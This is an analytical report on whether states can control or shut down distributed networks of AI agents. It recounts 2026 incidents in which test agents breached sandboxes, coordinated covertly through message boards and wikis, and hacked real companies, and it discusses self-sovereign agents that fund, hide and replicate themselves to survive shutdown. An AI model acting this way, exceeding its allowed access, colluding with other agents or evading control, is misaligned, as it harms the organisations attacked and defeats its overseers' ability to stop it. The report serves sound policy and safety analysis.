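# National Control of Widely Distributed Networks of AI Agents

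## What a distributed network of AI agents is and what it would mean for a state to control one

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions, such as running code or sending messages, over many steps. Many agents can run at once, on machines with different owners or in different countries, and they form an agent network when they exchange messages or share work. In July 2026, about 700 agents being tested at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, took part in a break-in at another company, though no person had ordered it.

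Whether a state acting alone could control or shut down an agent network depends on the network's design and on what counts as control. A government may be able to stop some networks within a day by ordering one company to cut off access to the model they run on. If the same agents ran on thousands of private machines in forty countries, there would be no single company that the government could order to stop them.

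### Models, machines and messages

The model inside an agent is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which the developer produces through training. Anyone who has the file and suitable chips and servers (compute) can run the model. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download (open weights) and cannot recall them afterwards. Others, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for their strongest models, keep the weights private and sell access to the model over the internet.

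An agent works in a loop. The model plans a step, acts through the tools available to it, observes the outcome and plans again, as Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues explain in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), a study for the Australian government. Ordinary software called the harness connects the model to the world by turning its output into actions and feeding back the results. A harness can run on almost any computer, while a large model needs expensive hardware, so the two are often far apart. An agent may act from a laptop in Lisbon while its model runs in a data centre in Virginia. Switching off the laptop would stop only that agent, while switching off the model would stop every agent that depends on it.

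Reid and colleagues define two agents as linked once one can affect what the other does or knows. The channel may be a direct request from program to program, a message in plain language, or a file that both can read and write. In a planned system, the operator gives each agent the others' addresses, or the agents look one another up in a registry. Agents can also communicate without this setup if they can write to a place that other agents visit, where one leaves a note and the next to find it replies. This happened in hacking tests at the UK government's AI Security Institute. The institute had deliberately given Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 internet access, as Anthropic noted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). According to the law firm Steptoe, separate runs of agents used a public repository on the code-hosting site GitHub as a message board, storing instructions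 and files that later runs used.

### Three designs

In design A, many agents call a model that one company serves. Thousands of customers may operate the agents from anywhere, but the weights stay on machines that the company owns or rents. The company could switch the network off today by refusing the agents' requests, one account at a time or all at once. A state with legal authority over the company could order it to do so.

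In design B, copies of the model run on rented servers at several cloud firms. Whoever started them had the model's weights, which the developer had published or someone had stolen. If a person is renting the servers, that person can shut them down, but may not be willing to. Each cloud firm can also close the accounts it hosts, though the rest of the network would keep running. Dean Ball, who writes the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, expects groups of agents to spread over dozens of cloud providers and thinks this would make them "extremely difficult to dismantle". He may be right, but an authority could at least list a few dozen cloud firms, since they have names, offices and billing records.

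Design C has no such list. The copies run on private computers, hijacked computers, or permissionless compute, which anyone can rent without an account, an identity check or a company's consent. Each owner can unplug only their own machine, so nobody can shut down all the copies. The owner of a hijacked computer may not know that a copy is running on it. A developer who published the weights has no more power over these copies than a bystander.

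Real networks may combine these designs. Ball imagines Claude models, which Anthropic serves, cooperating with models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which publishes their weights. Anthropic could then cut off access to Claude, but the rest of the network would keep running.

Reid and colleagues instead sort agent systems by the rules that bind the agents' operators. One organisation may govern every agent, several may accept a common framework, or agents may meet on the open internet under no central authority. This classification is meant to show where a single organisation's reach ends, and it does so well, but it does not show who can shut the agents down. Agents run by a thousand strangers on the open internet fall into the loosest tier, yet if they all call the same company's model, they form design A and that company can stop them.

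### The incidents of 2026

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its accompanying technical report give the fullest record of an agent network acting against its developer's intentions. They trace the incident back to May, when OpenAI was training new research models in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that restrict what an agent can do. For many of the tasks, OpenAI had given the agents no way to contact one another. On 12 May, an agent that was missing a file left a note asking for it on an internal server for software packages. Other agents found the note and added their own, turning the server into a message board. By 4 July, their traffic had put the server out of service. OpenAI rebuilt it, which wiped the board, and resumed its tests on 7 July. A day later, the agents had a new board, where they wrote messages in folder names.

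From 8 July, agents also reached the open internet. They were working on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill with 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. They searched for the answers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July they ran commands on 41 of its production servers, obtained credentials for several of its internal systems and downloaded four private code repositories. METR (2026), an evaluation organisation that investigated with Redwood Research, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents joined the attack.

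The messages affected what individual agents did. Some agents looked for vulnerabilities, others looked for credentials, and others coordinated the work. One agent paused because it had reasoned that it should not run unauthorised code on real infrastructure, but it went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Some agents read the board and declined to take part.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) attributed the intrusion to an autonomous agent system. Four days later, OpenAI connected the intrusion with its own tests.

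The most important fact for control is that the model's weights stayed on OpenAI's machines throughout. The agents operated on other companies' machines and left small programs there to fetch and execute commands, but the weights on OpenAI's machines generated those commands. As Ball observes, if everything else had failed, somebody could have found the right servers and switched them off. This was design A, and OpenAI did shut it down. It began stopping the test runs on 19 July. In the first hours of 20 July its staff disabled 311 repositories that had carried the agents' messages. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work involving that family of models and locked the weights, and on 25 July it ended all training and use of the model mainly responsible.

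Even so, the shutdown was incomplete at first. On 29 July OpenAI found and stopped another version from the same family, which had been running with little traffic. The company could also have acted weeks earlier, but did not see that it should. One of its teams had seen the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May, and on 27 June staff traced a security alert to the tests and advised that the run need not stop. A state that relies on a developer to shut down AI agents is exposed to the same kind of delay.

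In September, *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx, Slade Byrd, Kitts and colleagues, 2026) described about 18,000 posts by AI agents, mostly on a German-language wiki that people had edited only 20 times in the previous decade. Von Arx and colleagues believe these agents were distinct from the ones that attacked Hugging Face. The agents had timed questions to answer and apparently had permission to read the internet but not to write to it. They first managed to post on 24 May, and from 16 June they used the wiki to pass answers to one another. When the site's administrator deleted pages in alphabetical order, an agent made a backup page with a name beginning "ZZZ". Visitors from addresses related to OpenAI first appeared on 21 June, and the posting almost stopped a day later. Von Arx and colleagues think this was probably because the company intervened. OpenAI has since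 confirmed that its agents used wiki sites as message boards (Reuters, *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, 2026).

Outsiders had trouble telling what kind of network they were seeing. About 98.5 percent of the edits came from addresses in Microsoft's Azure cloud, according to Xinhua's *Study says OpenAI-linked AI agents used wiki to communicate, collaborate* (2026). Von Arx and colleagues also recorded addresses at two other cloud firms and on Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. An address shows where a message entered the internet, not where the weights are, so an observer who saw only the posts could have mistaken a network of design A for one of design B. According to Axios's *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), volunteers have since traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, but much of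 it lacks independent confirmation and they have not linked most of the new sites to any company. A government with no better information would not know whom to ask to switch the agents off.

The other companies' disclosures concern something simpler. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during hacking tests. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, and a misconfiguration had left them connected. In one case Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public store for Python software, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it in roughly an hour. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the day it found the first signs, 23 July. It initially judged the episodes closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' alignment.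 In September Anthropic added a fourth incident and revised that judgement: the models had explained away considerable evidence that their targets were real, and had acted recklessly. A single Claude instance was at work in every run, and Anthropic found no attempt to coordinate with other agents. (The British tests fall outside that finding.)

Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May, and said that the model stopped after determining that they were real. According to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), Google does not regard this as misalignment. Meta had made a similar admission in August (Reuters, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). A Meta spokesperson, quoted by the software developer Willison (2026), blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, a contractor involved in the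 tests behind all three disclosures. Because they share a contractor, the disclosures are weaker evidence of a general pattern than three independent cases would be. They show that a single agent can do damage far from the machine that holds its weights, but they provide little evidence about networks.

### Whose control, and over which agents

When OpenAI locked the weights, it used the control a developer has through its own servers, passwords and staff. A state normally has none of these, but it can compel people and firms within its jurisdiction or act directly on machines and cables. In design A, a state can order the company to use its control, if the state's own law allows such an order and the company has something to lose in the country. A state where the company has no servers or staff can only ask it to do so. In design C, a state can't work through the developer, because the developer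 no longer has control.

How a state can stop an agent also depends on what kind of agent it is. A rogue agent acts outside the control and against the intentions of its developer and operator. A self-sovereign agent, a term Ball takes from the AI safety researcher Dawn Song, pays for and maintains its own operation, so no person or firm can end it by withdrawing support. OpenAI's agents were rogue but not self-sovereign, since they neither copied their weights nor tried to obtain replacement compute. An agent could also be self-sovereign without being rogue, for example by earning its server rent through lawful work and harming nobody. Ball considers self-sovereign agents inevitable and would let the lawful ones trade, pursuing only the rogue ones. A government might well disagree, but it would still have to decide which kind it wanted to suppress, because cutting off support stops a rogue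 agent that runs on its developer's servers but not an agent that supports itself.

### Four degrees of control

The weakest degree of control is slowing, in which the authorities remove some copies or make them more expensive to run, so that the network grows or works less quickly than it otherwise would. As in epidemiology, the reproduction number *R* is the average number of new copies that one copy produces before somebody removes it. The network grows if *R* is above 1 and shrinks if *R* is below 1. If a network starts with *N* copies and *R* stays constant, it has *N* × *R*ⁿ copies after *n* rounds of copying. Starting from 1,000 copies, ten rounds at *R* = 1.5 lead to about 57,700. If enforcement lowers *R* to 1.2, the total is about 6,200, almost nine-tenths fewer, but the network is still growing. At *R* = 0.8, about 107 copies remain. The formula suits designs B and C, where copies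 make further copies. In design A, the number of agents depends on how many requests the company chooses to serve.

Domestic suppression means keeping the number of active copies inside a country's borders near zero. A state that does this could still be attacked, because copies abroad can act on machines inside the country. For example, OpenAI's agents took credentials from Hugging Face servers in four regions without running the model on any of those servers.

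Global suppression means that the number of active copies shrinks worldwide. In designs B and C, this requires a reproduction number below 1 across all countries together. A state that drives the reproduction number far below 1 within its borders has not achieved global suppression if the network grows faster elsewhere than it shrinks at home. In design A, the one state that can command the company may achieve global suppression alone.

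Eradication means removing every running copy and every stored copy that someone could restart. After the July break-in, OpenAI moved the model's weights into restricted storage and removed the copies from their original locations. The model is idle but still exists, and OpenAI did not need to eradicate it. With open weights, a state seeking eradication would have to find every drive in the world on which anyone had saved the file, because someone could restart the network from a single missed drive.

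## The argument that such networks could become ungovernable

Several authors argue that agent networks could become impossible to stop, or even to govern. They approach the matter from different directions, and none of them sets out every step. Put together, their argument runs as follows:

1. Model weights good enough to run such agents are outside any owner's control, or soon will be.
2. Copies of the model can obtain machines and money without continuing human help.
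3. The copies can spread across jurisdictions faster than authorities can act.
4. No single state can reach all the copies.
5. Therefore no single state can end the network.

The argument concerns designs B and C. It fails at premise 1 for design A, because the company that serves the model still controls the weights.

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion does not quite follow. Suppose a thousand copies run in forty countries and all rent their machines through one marketplace. A state that could close the marketplace would not have to reach the copies to end the network. The argument must therefore also assume that copies beyond a state's reach could keep running without anything the state controls. "End" is also ambiguous, since a state that cannot find every copy might still shrink the network.

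"What an agent network needs to keep running" tests the premises about weights, machines and money, and the sections on chips and payments cover whether a state could cut off the machines and the money. Police operations against botnets provide evidence about speed. "How much of a network one state must reach to stop it" covers reach and the unstated assumption, and the section on the internet covers whether a state could isolate copies that it cannot remove. The bans on file sharing and cryptocurrency test the conclusion itself on older networks.

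### Weights that nobody can recall

Premise 1 is already true of open weights. People still disagree about whether those weights are capable enough and how stronger ones might get out.

Botao Amber Hu of the University of Oxford and Helena Rong of New York University Shanghai have made the most detailed case for the argument as a whole. They study decentralised AI, which runs on blockchains and similar infrastructure with no central operator. A blockchain is a record that many computers keep jointly, so that no one of them can alter it alone. *Is Decentralized AI Governable?* (Hu and Rong, 2026) divides such a system into six layers: weights, training, compute, harness, identity and ownership. Their distinctive claim is that control can fail even if no layer is fully decentralised, because partial decentralisation at several layers adds up. For example, an agent might use open weights, run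 on a small computer in somebody's home and have an owner known only by a cryptocurrency address. Any one of these features alone would still leave the authorities some way to act against the agent, but all three together might not.

Hu and Rong point out that within days of an open model's release, people publish modified versions that have no connection to the original developer. They also expect training to move out of company data centres. The company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters (the numbers in the weights file), on a worldwide network of computers that anyone could join. Another group trained Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters, over the public internet. Neither result shows that a crowd could match the leading companies, but if one did, its model's weights would never have had an owner who could withhold them.

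The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, treats the same prospect as a threat to national security. Its report *Sovereign Agents* (2026), by Ben Hayum with Janet Egan and Caleb Withers, concerns agents that operate outside human control and "pursue open-ended, evolving survival", a phrase quoted in *Guilty On Two Counts* (Hermes, 2026), an AI-written blog post about the report. Euronews' *Beyond rogue AI, new 'sovereign agents' could evade every kill switch* (2026) contrasts these agents, which never stop, with agents that go rogue on a particular task. A self-sovereign agent might fund itself only until it finished a job, but the agents that worry CNAS aim to survive and have no such end point. Hermes also quotes the report on timing: "If sovereign agents are not already possible, they will be soon."

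According to CNAS's *Featured Reports*, the executive summary opens with the disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta that their agents had "escaped containment" during hacking tests. These incidents are weak evidence for premise 1 because OpenAI's weights stayed on its own machines and Anthropic's models were online only through a misconfiguration. The computer scientist Vishal Misra similarly objects that the agents were following their training inside lax sandboxes. If he is right, the remedy is better sandboxes, and the incidents provide little evidence about whether agents would try to survive on their own.

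One possible reply to Misra is that some of the behaviour went beyond the assigned task. *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could 'take over the entire Internet'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that METR found agents running experiments that endangered their own test scores because the results might help the larger group. Another is that lax sandboxes are themselves a reason for concern. If well-funded companies could not contain agents during their own tests, premise 1 requires only one comparable lapse in which the weights get out.

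In Dean Ball's version of the argument, which does not depend on a lapse, self-sovereign agents could escape during training or testing, break free from ordinary commercial use, or be released on purpose. Ball says he has met people, some of them wealthy, who intend to release such agents, either as performance art or because they believe mere computation can never be unsafe. He also argues that an agent needs no consciousness or wish for freedom to become self-sovereign. Any sufficiently capable agent with a long-term objective has reason to protect its compute, money and copies, because losing them would make the objective harder to achieve. Alignment might make one company's agents less inclined to do this, but nobody can make every company in the world align its agents.

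Ball concludes from this that self-sovereign agents are inevitable. Deliberate release is the strongest part of his case, since it requires only good enough open weights and one determined person, and no company's precautions would prevent it. But he claims only that such agents will exist. He finds it "deeply unclear" how many there will be, and thinks there may be comparatively few if living independently turns out not to pay.

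### Machines and money

Researchers at the National University of Singapore and the University of California, Berkeley base the second premise on two trends they observe in *Self-Sovereign Agent*. Agents are becoming more reliable at making decisions from start to finish, and they are finding more ways to earn money. An agent that did both well enough could become self-sovereign, and might save enough money to copy itself to other cloud services.

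Hu and Rong's February 2026 paper *Sovereign Agents* (not the CNAS report of the same title) describes infrastructure that could support this today. An agent can receive and spend money without a bank by holding the secret key to a cryptocurrency wallet. It can rent permissionless compute through marketplaces such as io.net, where software matches people who need chips with people who own them. It can also run inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a chip whose contents the machine's owner can't read or alter. Hu and Rong call the resulting resistance to interference "infrastructural hardness" and place systems on a spectrum from soft to hard. An agent that is soft on an ordinary cloud server would be hard if it ran on sealed chips in many people's homes.

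Hu and Rong's main example is Spore.fun, a platform on which agents create new agents. Each agent issues its own cryptocurrency token, pays for its sealed compute from the proceeds, and reproduces once the total market value of its token crosses a threshold. By the time of their May paper, they had counted five generations of offspring. They report that the people who launched the first agents can't inspect them, take their funds or shut them down.

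Spore.fun shows that an agent population can finance some reproduction, but it is far from being a network that could survive a hostile government. Its income depends on people choosing to buy the tokens. Hu and Rong acknowledge that agents of this kind rely on token markets for money, machine owners for compute and blockchains for coordination. The seal prevents the owner from looking inside the chip, but the owner can still switch off the machine.

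Another of their examples, an AI-run account on the social network X called Truth Terminal, is even weaker because X could have suspended it at any time. The account obtained $50,000 in Bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen, and a token that its supporters launched reached a peak valuation of $1 billion.

Ball himself raises the most serious objection to premise 2. He concedes that large language models, unlike almost all other software, are costly to run, since every active copy uses chips, electricity and cooling. Ordinary malware largely avoids this cost by running unnoticed on its victims' computers. Ball regards the cost as the only intrinsic limit on how far agents can multiply, so in his view any other limit would have to come from human institutions.

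Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer at the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, thinks the limit is strong. In *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, an Axios article (Sabin, 2026), he notes that attackers who use a commercial model depend on a company that can watch them and cut them off. Those who use an open model avoid this oversight but still have to pay for chips and servers. In both cases, Lee argues, defenders have a "clear leash" that they never had with botnets.

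Ball replies that agents would support themselves. Some would take small jobs on online labour platforms, though he expects competition among agents to push pay down to barely enough to keep them running. Others would turn to crime, such as stealing money or searching large datasets for secrets they could use to blackmail people. Agents could also hijack computers with suitable chips and leave the owners to pay for the electricity. The limit Lee describes would then hold only if such computers were scarce or well defended.

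Neither Lee nor Ball gives figures for this, but suppose a copy costs $40 a day to run and earns $50. It saves $10 a day and can eventually pay to start another copy. If competition lowers its earnings to $35, it uses up its savings and stops. A government could produce the same result by making payments harder to receive or compute more expensive to rent. Premise 2 therefore depends on prices as much as on technology, and whether it is true could change from year to year.

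### Speed and reach

Premise 3 means that the reproduction number, *R*, stays above 1 despite everything the authorities do. The best-known forecast of this kind comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026. In a passage Franzen quotes in full, he worried that a more capable version of the OpenAI swarm might be able to seize "the entire internet with a persistent botnet" within a year, or even six months. He put the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars.

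Of the four versions, only Amodei's gives a date and a price. It covers March to September 2027, so it is still untested. He was describing what a swarm might be able to do, in an essay arguing that companies should slow the growth of AI capabilities. Some reports made the warning sound more definite. For example, the summary in *Anthropic CEO calls for immediate slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) kept only the shorter of his two time limits. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, soon agreed publicly that the industry should pace itself, but the post that Franzen quotes does not mention the botnet.

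Security specialists quickly objected. Numa Dhamani, head of machine learning at the security firm iVerify, told Sabin that taking over the entire internet would be nearly impossible and very expensive, even for AI agents, because the internet consists of many different networks and technologies. She also asked what "take over" would mean in practice. Greg Notch, chief technology officer at another security firm, Expel, called the idea "far-fetched" and complained that nobody had shown how to get from concept to reality. Sabin adds that the OpenAI agents behind the forecast had their safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, switched off for a hacking test.

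Others in the industry sided with Amodei. Rahul Madduluri, chief technology officer of the security company Doppel, said that persistent swarms could already cause many billions of dollars in damage and would need to compromise only a few widely used software suppliers to have global effects. Jack Nelson of Ivanti argued that thousands of agents making "good enough" decisions at machine speed could be very disruptive.

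These replies answer Dhamani on damage but hardly address control, since a swarm could do enormous harm in an afternoon and be gone within a week. Premise 3 depends on the word "persistent", which neither Amodei nor his defenders explain in much detail. The internet's variety, which Dhamani points to, would make a takeover harder, but it would also hinder a government, because the copies that did get established would be on many kinds of machines with many different owners.

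There is some evidence that AI can help malicious software spread quickly. Sabin reports that researchers at Calif used AI models to help build a worm, a program that copies itself from one victim to the next. It could take over accounts on the Chinese messaging app WeChat and reach each victim's contacts without anyone clicking on anything. But a worm like this is a small program that does not have to carry a large model with it. If it plants small programs that get their instructions from a model running elsewhere, authorities who find that model can disable all of them at once.

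Just Security describes a more worrying possibility, in which attackers install small AI models on the machines they have broken into. These models could make tactical decisions without outside guidance, and Google has already observed early versions in real attacks. Agents could also keep changing their behaviour and their chain of command, which would make them harder to detect and disrupt than conventional intrusion tools. But a model small enough to spread quickly and hide on an ordinary computer would probably be less capable than the ones behind the OpenAI incident.

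The fullest argument for premise 4 comes from *Is Decentralized Artificial Intelligence Governable?* (Hu, Rong and Tay, 2025), which gives four reasons why existing law falls short. The agents operate across borders, so no nation's laws fully cover them. Their technology is designed to resist outside control. Punishing the people who launched an agent may not stop it. The agent itself is not a legal person, so nobody can sue or prosecute it.

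Hu and Rong extend this argument by examining the infrastructure an agent runs on, from the bottom up. The company that owns an undersea cable carries encrypted traffic without knowing what is in it. The computers that maintain a blockchain process every valid transaction, whoever sent it. The owner of a sealed chip can't see which program is running on it, and neither can the manufacturer, which designed it that way. None of them could carry out a regulator's order to stop a particular agent.

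That difficulty is real, but it applies to orders aimed at one agent, and a state could still issue broader ones. The owner of a sealed chip cannot pick out the offending program, but could obey an order to disconnect the whole machine. A manufacturer could also leave the sealing feature out of its next product. Such measures would also harm lawful users, perhaps in large numbers, so a state's control depends partly on how much of that harm it will accept.

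### Impossible to eradicate or impossible to govern

Governing an agent network means influencing how many copies run, what they do, or who answers for them. A state that slows a network or keeps it outside its borders is governing it to some degree, even if it never finds the last copy. The claim that no state can govern a network therefore needs much more evidence than the claim that no state can eradicate it. Authors who have shown only that eradication is impossible often write as though the network were ungovernable.

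The inference from "unstoppable" to "ungovernable" is clearest in the abstract of the 2025 paper. Hu compares the resilience of decentralised AI to a virus spreading through biological networks, and calls the systems "unstoppable in the wild" and, in the conventional sense, "ungovernable". But the comparison suggests that governments can control something they cannot eliminate. They have eradicated only one human virus, smallpox, but have greatly reduced the harm from many others through vaccination and quarantine. The abstract of a talk on the same subject, on a site run by NYU Alumni, describes agents as "inherently ungovernable" under traditional legal frameworks, then proposes a different way of governing them.

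By 2026 the argument had become more precise. In their May paper, Hu and Rong distinguish an accountability gap, where the authorities can find nobody responsible for a system, from an incapacitation gap, where they can find somebody but that person has no power to stop it. The example of an incapacitation gap is Tornado Cash, a program on the Ethereum blockchain that mixes users' cryptocurrency to hide who paid whom. In 2024 a court sentenced its co-founder Alexey Pertsev to more than five years in prison for money laundering, but the program kept running.

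Hu and Rong conclude that punishment and sanctions had "no causal purchase on the running code". This is true of the code, but they also cite research showing that sanctions sharply reduced the money passing through Tornado Cash, because intermediaries complied. The authorities failed to eradicate the program but made it much less useful. The case counts against Hu and Rong's broader thesis that rules addressed to people cannot govern such systems, since the intermediaries were people and companies obeying a rule.

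The argument's second unsupported step involves the word "unilateral". In their February paper, Hu and Rong define an agent's sovereignty as the practical absence of "unilateral override power" over its continued existence, meaning that no single party can shut it down. A cloud company or a software developer may have no way around that, but a state can give orders to many parties at once. If fifty companies in one country each host a fiftieth of a network, none of them can end it alone, but their government can end it by ordering all fifty to shut down their parts.

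In the February paper, Hu and Rong call it premature to conclude that governance is hopeless. They suggest working through the agents' economic dependencies, constraints that designers build in before release, and coordinated action by several parties. The May paper denies that decentralised AI is ungovernable "in any absolute sense". It proposes governing through the people who build the underlying systems, such as the makers of sealed chips and the developers of blockchains. There are fewer of these people than there are agents, and governments can find them. A single state's control therefore depends heavily on whether they are within its jurisdiction. Hu and Rong also warn that agents may move to more permissive blockchains, and that the technical standards they discuss can bind only the agents that use them.

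Ball makes a similar leap at one point, when he writes that because self-sovereign agents are inevitable, neither a ban on open weights nor any other regulation "will solve the problem". Their inevitability means that regulation cannot prevent every such agent from existing, but it could still keep their numbers low. Ball's own estimate of their numbers depends on how well independence pays, which laws can affect. In any case, his main argument against a total ban is that it would be unwise. He fears it would drive lawful agents into crime, much as he believes the War on Drugs worsened the drug trade. He would rather give agents persistent identities and freeze the assets of those that break the law, which presupposes that agents can be governed.

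The subtitle of the CNAS report, "The Pathway to Irreversible Loss of Control", can cause the same confusion. Releasing a set of weights may well be irreversible, but the number of running copies can still fall, because each copy needs a machine and someone to pay for the electricity, willingly or not.

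## What an agent network needs to keep running

A copy of an AI agent needs model weights, a machine that can run them, and money for the machine unless somebody else is unknowingly paying for it. It also needs credentials, meaning the accounts, passwords and secret keys that give it access to other systems. To work as a network, the copies also need a way to communicate. In designs B and C, unlike design A, somebody (so far nearly always a person) has to obtain all five without the developer's help.

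*Self-Sovereign Agent*, by Wenjie Qu, Dawn Song and two co-authors, describes four properties an agent would need to take over from that person. An agent has operational independence if it carries out its tasks without anyone overseeing it in real time. It has resource autonomy if it can acquire and spend enough money or computing capacity to keep going without a sponsor. It has persistence if it can move or copy itself between machines, so that no single party can easily shut it down. It has adaptive capability if it can change its strategies and tools when its surroundings change.

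An agent may have some of these properties without the others. One that paid its own bills but could not copy itself would still stop when its server did, even if it had money left. Qu and his co-authors describe persistence as a race in which new copies must start faster than anyone takes old ones down, which is the same as having a reproduction number (*R*) above 1. If a copy starts a new one every five days on average and survives for ten, *R* is 2. If the authorities find it after four days, *R* is 0.8 and the network shrinks. Losing a supply can therefore hurt a network either by ending copies that are running or by slowing how quickly new ones start.

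### Weights

Designs B and C both use weights that were either published or stolen. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, has 753 billion parameters and takes up 1.51 terabytes, according to Willison. Even if Z.ai took the weights down, a running copy could still send them to another machine.

Removing the public download would still slow a network a little. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could install working copies on other machines. In some runs the agent fetched the weights from Hugging Face instead of copying the file it already had, though nobody had suggested this. Large files are also slow to transfer. GLM-5.2 takes nearly three and a half hours at 1 gigabit per second, and a week from a home connection uploading at 20 megabits per second. The delay hardly matters between data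 centres, but it limits how fast a network of design C could copy itself from one home to another.

The same tests show how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones. Each model had to break into a deliberately weak server and leave a working copy of a model there. In runs where the model did not refuse, Anthropic's Opus 4.5, from November 2025, succeeded 16 percent of the time, and Opus 4.6, from February 2026, succeeded 81 percent of the time. By May 2026 the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B had reached 33 percent. Its score falls between those of the two Anthropic models, so the lag on this task was roughly three to six months. Qwen had already matched OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released in March.

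Unless somebody steals newer weights, a network of design B or C runs on models roughly as capable as the closed models of a few months earlier. A government can use today's closed models to preview what such a network will soon be able to do, but it has only those few months to prepare.

### Compute

A copy of an agent stops immediately if it loses the machine it runs on, whether that is a cloud firm's server or a hijacked computer. However, anyone who has the model's weights and the agent's stored memory can restart it elsewhere.

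The amount of memory a model needs largely determines what it costs to run. A model with 1 trillion parameters, stored at 4 bits (half a byte) each, takes up 500 gigabytes. It fits on a server with eight 80-gigabyte chips, which have 640 gigabytes between them. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the server costs 8 × 24 × $2 = $384 a day. The same calculation for two current open-weight models gives these figures:

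| Model | Memory for the weights | 80 GB chips | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical model, 1 trillion parameters at 4 bits | 500 GB | 8 | $384 |
| GLM-5.2 at 4 bits | 377 GB | 8 | $384 |
| GLM-5.2 at full size | 1,510 GB | 24 | $1,152 |
| Qwen3.6-27B at 16 bits | 54 GB | 1 | $48 |

GLM-5.2 at 4 bits would just fit on six chips, for $288 a day, but servers usually come with eight, and the spare memory holds the text that each agent is working on. Rents vary with demand, and the daily cost changes in proportion. At $4 per chip-hour, every figure in the last column doubles.

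One server can support many agents. GLM-5.2 writes about 103 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, a deeplearning.ai article. The testing firm Artificial Analysis, which Willison quotes, found that it writes about 43,000 tokens per benchmark task, so a task takes around seven minutes. If the eight-chip server matched that speed and handled one request at a time, it could serve eight agents each doing one such task an hour. Servers normally handle many requests at once. Assuming this one could handle twenty without slowing down, it could serve about 170 agents.

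A government therefore can't reliably use the number of agents to estimate how many machines it would have to find. Under the second assumption, a network of a thousand agents could run on six servers.

Agents might avoid such servers by using cheaper hardware. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reports Anthropic's attempts to run small models on household devices. One attempt split a model with 26 billion parameters across 15 Android TV boxes. The boxes cost about $55 each (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*), so the set cost about $825. The model produced 0.39 tokens per second. At that speed, a 43,000-token task that takes GLM-5.2 seven minutes would take almost 31 hours. Agents on hardware like this would be hard to find but very slow, so they would earn little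 and take a long time to copy themselves.

#### Permissionless compute

*Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (Hu and Long, 2026) cites Venice.ai as an example of permissionless compute already on sale. Venice.ai sells the use of open-weight models for cryptocurrency without requiring an account.

Venice.ai is still a company, and it could refuse requests or obey a court order. An agent that buys its model's output from such a service is close to design A, even though the weights are open, because the agent stops working if the seller stops serving it. To fit design C, the agent would have to rent bare machines and run the weights itself.

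It is unclear how many suitable machines the network could rent this way. A marketplace's total number of chips can mislead, because GLM-5.2 needs eight large chips wired closely together, and a thousand home computers with one graphics card each are not equivalent to 125 eight-chip servers. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey by researchers who mostly work on blockchains, concludes that decentralised infrastructure has yet to see real adoption in mainstream AI. It also calls for promoters of this infrastructure to compare its costs with those of ordinary clouds more rigorously. Until this market matures, a large network of design C would probably have to rely on hijacked machines, on small models, or on ordinary cloud firms, which would move it towards design B.

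#### Trusted execution environments

Intel and Nvidia both make chips with trusted execution environments, the sealed areas that even a machine's owner cannot read. The chip can also issue a certificate that proves which program it ran. Engineers originally developed the technology to protect customers' data in the cloud. Allen and colleagues report that it now helps to build nearly half of the blocks, or batches of transactions, on the Ethereum blockchain.

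An agent can generate the key to its cryptocurrency wallet inside the sealed area, so that nobody else ever sees it. Police who seized the machine could stop the copy of the agent running on it, but if the seal held, they could not take the money or read the agent's memory to learn where other copies were.

### Money

According to *Self-Sovereign Agent*, to break even an agent must earn enough to pay for the model, servers, tools, outside services, transaction fees and repeated failed attempts.

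Qu and his co-authors cite an agent that wrote more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. A GLM-5.2 server costs $2,688 a week at the rent assumed above, so this agent could not have paid for one alone. If eight agents split the rent equally, each would owe $336 and this one would still lose money, but if 170 did, it would owe about $16 and keep most of its earnings. Sharing servers makes agents affordable, but it also concentrates the network on fewer machines, which makes it easier to shut down. A network that spread out to escape the authorities would have to earn much more per agent.

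The paper, dated April 2026, names several obstacles that still kept agents from earning steadily. In a 2025 benchmark, one leading agent completed only 2.5 percent of a set of realistic freelance projects to a professional standard, though newer models would probably do better. Few tests measured revenue and running costs together, so an agent could finish a job and still lose money on it. Agents also made small errors early in long jobs and then built on them. When they tried to improve their own instructions or memory, they sometimes became worse at tasks they could already do. Qu and his co-authors do not expect larger models alone to remove these obstacles.

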